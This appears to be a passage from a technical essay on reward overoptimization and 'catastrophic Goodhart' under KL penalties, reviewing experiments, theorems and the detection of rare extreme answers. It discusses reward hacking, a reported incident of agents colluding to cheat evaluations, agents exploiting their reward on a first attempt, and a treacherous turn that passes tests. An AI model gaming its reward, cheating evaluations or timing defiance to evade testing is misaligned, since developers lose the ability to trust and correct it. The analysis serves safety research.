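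Raising a score to a power also preserves the ranking of answers, whereas adding an independent error can change it. A policy that kept only the highest-scoring 1% of base answers would therefore keep the same answers at every power. Theorem 5 does not describe this experiment, because in that theorem selection loses its true gain when independent errors dominate the ranking. If the judged reward falls, the original proxy must already have ranked some poor answers highly, and raising it to a power makes training favour them more.

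The evidence for a heavier tail is also indirect, because it measures the lower tail of the reward, while overoptimization depends on the upper tail. Zhang and colleagues report that for the eighth power, the average of exp(tr), where r is the reward, rises from 1.80 to about 5.8 million. They quote these values at t = −0.4, where large negative rewards dominate the average.

The judge is also a model. Zhang and colleagues say that it agrees with human judgement better than the proxy does, but it can still make errors on unfamiliar text. A collapse in its score could partly reflect such errors, and a stable score does not guarantee that people would still like the answers. Each policy's position on the divergence axis is also uncertain, because Zhang and colleagues estimated Rényi divergences from only 16 prompts, and high-order divergences depend on rare, very large probability ratios.

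Nor does their theorem on Rényi divergence guarantee the levelling off, since it covers a fixed budget and the runs used a penalty.

### Added noise

To check the power transformation, Zhang and colleagues added random Weibull noise to the reward instead, with exponents from 0.2 to 0.5. They subtracted the mean of the noise to keep each answer's expected reward the same. Under orders 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, the judged reward again rose and levelled off. They say that KL was unstable with this noise too, but they give detailed results only for the higher orders, so KL and the higher orders can't be compared directly.

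This noise also differs from the error X in the theory, which is fixed for each answer. The added noise has an expected value of zero for every answer, so no policy can gain from it on average, and the optimal policy under any penalty is the same as without it. The check therefore tests whether training still works with heavy-tailed noise in its updates, not whether a penalty prevents a policy from exploiting a heavy-tailed error.

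### Tilting a pool of sampled responses

Aouad and colleagues computed the exponential tilt directly to avoid the complications of training. For each of 128 test prompts, they sampled 8,192 responses from Qwen3-4B-Instruct and treated the pool as the base policy, giving each response equal probability. They then multiplied each probability by the exponential of the proxy score divided by β and renormalized. This gives the exact average gold reward and KL divergence for the pool at any β. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold scores.

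The proxies were trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest average gold reward that a proxy reached at any strength of tilting grew roughly like √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. The fit of 97–99% reported earlier was for preference labels without noise. When random noise reversed about a third of the labels, the same form explained about 95% of the variation for the two smaller of the three proxies, the only ones tested with noise.

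The results rule out growth as fast as √M but do not settle whether growth follows ln M or √(ln M), because √(ln M) is almost a straight line in ln M over this range. For the smallest proxy without label noise, √(ln M) explained 99.1% of the variation, ln M 98.8%, √M 80% and M 56%. With noisy labels, ln M fitted slightly better than √(ln M).

The gold scores were not Gaussian, although the theory behind the formula assumes they are. For the four prompts Aouad and colleagues examined closely, the lower tail of the scores was longer than the upper tail.

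A pool of 8,192 responses cannot show what happens in the far tail. The KL divergence cannot exceed ln 8,192, or 9.01 nats. As in any finite space, the tilted distribution exists for every β and concentrates on the highest-scoring response as β falls.

Suppose the error is exponentially distributed with mean 1 and β is 0.5, below the critical value. The average error over all possible responses can then grow without limit. An experiment on a finite pool would still measure a finite average error, but its value would depend on the size of the pool. Under the tilt, the average error is about 9 on a pool of 8,192 responses and about 14 on a pool of a million.

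A power-law tail can be even harder to detect. In the earlier example with the tail 1/x³, a policy with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats raised the average error by 15 points by using answers with errors above 1,000, which the base policy produces once in a billion responses. The 128 pools together contain about a million responses, so the chance that any response has an error that large is about 0.1%. Reinforcement learning might still reach such answers because it samples from the policy as it changes. Aouad and colleagues leave policy training and human preferences to future work.

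The runs by Kwa and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues show that training with a KL penalty can go wrong when researchers deliberately make the reward's tail heavy. These runs do not show that ordinary reward errors are heavy-tailed, and the available samples mostly suggest light tails over the range they cover. The pools of Aouad and colleagues could support a more direct test because every response has both a proxy score and a gold score. If the two scores are put on a common scale, their difference estimates the error.

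## Whether zero true gain amounts to catastrophe

Even with a heavy-tailed error, the theorems behind catastrophic Goodhart imply only that the true gain can vanish, leaving the optimized policy as good, on average, as the base policy. The developer has wasted the cost of training, but users still have a system as useful as before. Kwa and colleagues use "catastrophic" in this sense, for optimization that ends up "no better than not optimizing at all", so a claim of greater harm needs a further argument.

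In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) reserve the word "catastrophe" for something worse than zero true gain. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between two baselines. The higher baseline is the best expected performance of a policy chosen without any information about the environment or about what people want, such as a robot with random controls that falls over and lies still. The lower is the performance of a highly capable agent that maximizes an arbitrary reward. Such a robot is "useless but benign", and so is a harmless base policy that training fails to improve.

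### Useless and harmful over-optimization

El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when over-optimizing a proxy is useless and strong when it is harmful. Formally, they consider the correlation between the proxy and the true utility among answers that score above a threshold. The law is weak if this correlation goes to zero as the threshold rises, and strong if it becomes negative.

When error and utility are independent, their tails determine which law applies. Suppose V is uniform between 0 and 1. With an exponential error of rate 1, the correlation is zero at every threshold above 1, and the average V stays at 0.58, compared with its base value of 0.5. With a power-law error of finite variance, the correlation becomes negative, and the average V rises and then falls back to 0.5. If V and the error are both standard Gaussian, the correlation falls so slowly that it is still roughly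 0.2 among the top one in a million answers, and the average V keeps rising.

For power-law errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest as a rule of thumb that selecting a smaller share of candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive, where ρ is the correlation before selection. With a correlation of 0.99, that share is 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

"Harmful" in this test means worse than stopping earlier, not worse than the base policy. Selection never lowers the average V below its base value if the error is independent.

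Majka and El-Mhamdi do not assume independence, and they define weak and strong versions of Goodhart's law by what happens to the average true utility. The law is weak if the average stays below some level short of the maximum, and strong if it falls to the minimum.

| Utility and error | Average V as the threshold rises | Term used by El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Term used by Majka and El-Mhamdi |
|---|---|---|---|
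| Both Gaussian, independent | grows without limit | very weak | benign |
| Uniform V, exponential error, independent | levels off below the maximum | weak | weak |
| Uniform V, power-law error, independent | returns to the base average | strong | weak |
| Exponential V, power-law error that is large only when V is small | falls to the minimum | strong | strong |

The last row is their main example. V is exponential with mean 1, so its minimum is zero. With parameters matching the running example, an answer with true utility v has an error above x with probability exp(−v(x³ − 1)), for x above 1. Averaged over all answers, this probability is 1/x³, the same tail as in the running example. But an error of 20 is likely only if v is below about 1/8,000, so selecting for large errors selects nearly worthless answers. The average V is 3.5 at a threshold of 5, 1.1 at a threshold of 10 and 0.001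 at a threshold of 20.

Majka and El-Mhamdi also find that a lighter error tail makes V fall faster in this example. If the error's tail is 1/x^a, the average V eventually falls like 1/t^a, where t is the threshold. So the weight of the tail does not by itself determine how harmful an error is.

V still cannot fall more than one point below its base average, and a small KL budget limits the loss further. A policy with errors above 1,000 in 1% of its answers has a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the base policy, but it loses only about 0.01 points of V because the other 99% of its answers are as good as before. A large loss at a small divergence requires a few extremely bad answers.

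### Rare but very large losses

A small KL divergence limits how far the average of V can fall only if large losses are exponentially rare under the base policy. The following table gives the largest possible fall for three lower tails of V.

| Losses under the base policy | 0.0003 nats | 0.15 nats | 10 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, standard deviation 1 | 0.02 | 0.55 | 4.5 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 0.02 | 0.65 | 12.6 |
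| Power law, tail 1/x³ | no limit | no limit | no limit |

The last row follows from applying Theorem 1 to the loss, −V, which is heavy-tailed here. If the new policy puts a total probability of c/t on answers with V below −t, the average of V falls by about c or more, while the KL divergence approaches zero as t grows. Since c can be arbitrarily large, no KL budget above zero limits the expected loss.

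This argument shows that such policies exist, but not that training would favour them. Training raises the proxy reward, so it would favour a policy that produces disasters only if those disasters also scored highly, which requires the error on each to exceed the loss in true reward.

To see what happens when they coincide, take the error with tail 1/x³ and a standard Gaussian true utility V, but set V to minus half the error in answers where the error exceeds 1,000. The proxy reward for these answers is half their error, so it is still heavy-tailed. A policy that produces them 1% of the time raises the average proxy reward by 7.5 points and lowers the average V by the same amount, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. If the policy instead uses only errors above one million, in one answer out of 100,000, both averages change by the same amounts as before and the divergence is 0.0003 nats.

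The base policy produces these answers once in a billion samples, so they lower its average V by less than a millionth of a point. They also barely change the correlation between U and V under the base policy, which is 0.76. A developer who compared scores with careful human judgements on a million ordinary answers would probably find nothing wrong.

The damage depends on the ratio of loss to error. If the loss is a share a of the error, each point of proxy reward gained through these answers lowers true utility by a/(1 − a) points, which is 0.11 at a = 0.1 and 9 at a = 0.9. If losses have a maximum, the damage becomes negligible at small divergences. With a maximum loss of 100 points, a policy that produces an extreme answer once in 100,000 loses at most 0.001 points on average.

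In the online discussion of *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, one of its authors makes the same point more generally. He expects error to depend on utility, so that expected utility is determined mostly by the quality of outcomes with extremely high error. The post's example is an agent trained to maximize its expected wealth, whose optimal policy includes a tiny chance of hacking its bank account or causing hyperinflation. Hacking the account might do its owners little harm. Hyperinflation would give the agent an enormous nominal balance and ruin many people, so the error and the loss would be large in the same outcome.

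### Trade-offs at extreme outputs

Kwa and colleagues cite a reason to expect high scores and large losses to go together. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world by a list of attributes that people value, such as advertising revenue, content diversity and community well-being on a social media platform. Resources are limited, and the proxy includes only some of the attributes. If an optimizer maximizes the proxy, every attribute missing from it falls to its lowest possible value, because otherwise the optimizer could take resources from that attribute and raise the proxy further.

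Their Theorem 2 gives conditions under which this lowers people's well-being below any level we choose. A large enough change to the world in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and the lowest possible value of some missing attribute must be low enough.

An example in Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* shows how much depends on that lowest value. True utility is x + y, the proxy is x, and the resource limit is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The world starts at x = 3 and y = 3, with a true utility of 6.

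| Lowest possible y | Proxy at its maximum | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.7 |
| −100 | 4.32 | −95.7 |

An optimizer that maximizes only x will lower y from 0 to −100 even though this frees almost no resources. If y cannot go below 0, the loss is small, and starting from x = 2 and y = 2 there would be a small gain. Neth therefore objects that Theorem 2 shows only that optimization would be harmful if the lower bounds were low, which they may not be. He adds that the theorem's first condition excludes every true utility with a lower limit, even though optimizing a proxy can plainly do harm when such a limit exists.

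The model also has no KL penalty, and its optimizer moves the whole world to the proxy's maximum. A policy with a small KL divergence leaves most of its outputs unchanged, so the trade-off applies only in the rare outputs that earn the extreme scores. The trade-off can still produce a large expected loss, but only if the losses in those outputs grow roughly in proportion to their errors, as in the example with a = 0.5.

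Marklund and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about very capable agents by counting information. A proxy must contain enough information about people's preferences to pick out an acceptable outcome in any situation, which in their model takes at least D/p bits. Here p is the highest expected probability with which a capable agent could bring about any one outcome, and D measures how far the safety threshold lies above what optimizing an arbitrary reward achieves. If the threshold is 0.5, optimizing an arbitrary reward achieves 0.001, and p is one in a million, the proxy needs about 4 million bits. For a coding agent whose outcomes are long histories of logs and requests, they estimate millions or billions of terabytes.

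This lower bound assumes that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of another. A second version assumes the agent generalizes perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not between groups. Real reward models generalize less neatly, so the bound is hard to apply to them.

The same paper suggests that a KL penalty can help. In its Theorem 3, an agent chooses among policies, with a KL penalty for departing from a uniform choice among the best uninformed ones. If those policies sometimes differ in true reward, some proxy with very little information improves the expected true reward when the penalty is strong enough. The theorem assumes finitely many policies and outcomes, and true rewards between −1 and 1, which rules out rare losses of unlimited size.

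### Reliance on a system that has not improved

A policy with zero true gain can also do harm if people believe it has improved. Suppose a base model answers 90% of questions correctly and reviewers catch nine out of ten of its mistakes, so 1% of the answers reaching users are wrong. If the developer sees a higher reward, concludes that the model is reliable enough to skip the review, and does so, that share rises to 10%, although the model is as accurate as before.

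El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a choice of this sort. A recommendation algorithm offers a user content over 100 rounds, and the user's tastes drift towards what they have already seen. The test used to choose the algorithm assumes that tastes are ten times more firmly anchored than they are. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, test scores and true scores correlate at 0.8. The candidate with the best test score scores 61,099 in the test but 986 in use, where the best candidate would have scored 56,539. They do not regard this as compelling evidence about real systems, but conclude that a correlation between a measure and a goal is not a strong argument that maximizing the measure is safe.

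A developer will rely on a model only if its score is believable. In the training run that rewarded the word "the", the proxy reward passed one billion, which would make any developer suspicious. A modest rise is more persuasive, and it does not require a heavy tail. The earlier light-tailed error that inflated only mediocre answers also raised the proxy reward with little true gain. The harm comes from the developer's decision to rely on the model, so independently checking its answers before deployment could prevent it.

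### Detecting and reaching extreme answers

*Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* originally claimed that it could be impossible to distinguish a policy that exploits a heavy-tailed error from the base policy by observing its actions. A commenter objected that the policy would have to produce some extreme answers during training to learn from them, and that rewards high enough for such rare answers to change the policy would be easy to catch as outliers. The author called this a fair criticism and changed "impossible" to "difficult".

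The objection is strong because rewards are much easier to check than answers. If one in 100,000 of a policy's answers has a reward error above one million, a manual review of 1,000 answers would probably find none of them, since the chance of seeing one is only 1%. But a training run with a million samples would contain about ten. These would score above roughly one million, while ordinary answers score around 1.5, so a simple alarm on the largest reward would find them.

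Extreme answers that are too rare to sample would not trigger the alarm, but ordinary reinforcement learning could not learn from them either. With the tail 1/x³, the largest error in a million base samples is typically about 100. Training could reach larger errors in stages, as in the earlier Weibull example. But if the policy produced errors above 100 in 10% of its answers, the next million samples would contain about 100,000 of them, which would be easy to notice.

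A policy could avoid leaving this record by producing extreme answers it had never tried before. The commenter describes a model that aims to maximize whatever its reward signal is, works out the reward function and exploits it on the first attempt, but considers this story much more specific and speculative. The author still worries about future training methods that optimize better and are harder to inspect. For example, an agent might simulate situations internally without ever producing a complete sequence of actions that developers could score. He says he has no particular sense that the field is moving in this direction.

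Agents have since done real damage through behaviour directed at a score. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines a multi-day attack by OpenAI agents on the AI company Hugging Face. SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* quotes the investigation's finding that the main motive seemed to be understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked. The attack does not test the theorem, which concerns the tail of the error under a KL penalty.

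### Bounding the reward

Developers can also remove the heavy tail by keeping the reward within a fixed range, as Kwa and colleagues suggest. This counters the loss of 7.5 points in the earlier example, because disastrous answers can no longer receive enormous scores. If the reward has a range of R, the exponential tilt cannot multiply any answer's probability by more than exp(R/β).

Whether that is enough depends on β. Suppose R is 1 and the base policy causes a disaster that loses a million points once in a billion answers, for an expected loss of 0.001 points per answer. At β = 1, the tilt can raise this loss to at most 0.0027. At β = 0.1, it can multiply the loss by up to 22,000, to 22 points.

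The error can be unbounded even when the reward is bounded, because the error is the reward minus the true utility. A disaster with an ordinary reward therefore has a huge positive error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out that when the reward has no long upper tail, the upper tail of the error is essentially the lower tail of the true utility. An alarm for unusually high rewards would then not help, because the disaster's reward would look normal.

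Bounding can also remove information that the agent needs. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose developer clips its profits and losses to a fixed range. The agent then has no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one. But researchers routinely clip changes in Atari game scores to between −1 and 1, and Kwa and colleagues think this clipping can be harmless when the reward is not the true goal anyway.

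### Comparison with a treacherous turn

*Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* argues that a policy that behaves normally almost all the time but occasionally does something extreme is not making a treacherous turn, despite the resemblance. In a treacherous turn, an AI system cooperates until it expects to succeed in acting against its developers. An AI that attempts a coup has its own goals, understands its situation and picks the moment with the best chance of success, whereas a policy can exploit a heavy-tailed error without any of this. The balance between reward and KL divergence determines how often the policy does something extreme, and that frequency is unrelated to the best rate for attempting a coup.

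The difference affects how well testing works. A policy that produces extreme answers at random does so at the same rate whether or not anyone is watching, provided the test prompts resemble those in use. If the rate is 1%, 300 test answers have a 95% chance of including at least one extreme answer, but if it is one in 100,000, reaching that chance takes 300,000 answers. An AI system that waits for its opportunity could pass any number of such tests. A single extreme answer produced at random could still do just as much damage, because the damage depends on what the answer does, not on why the policy produced it.
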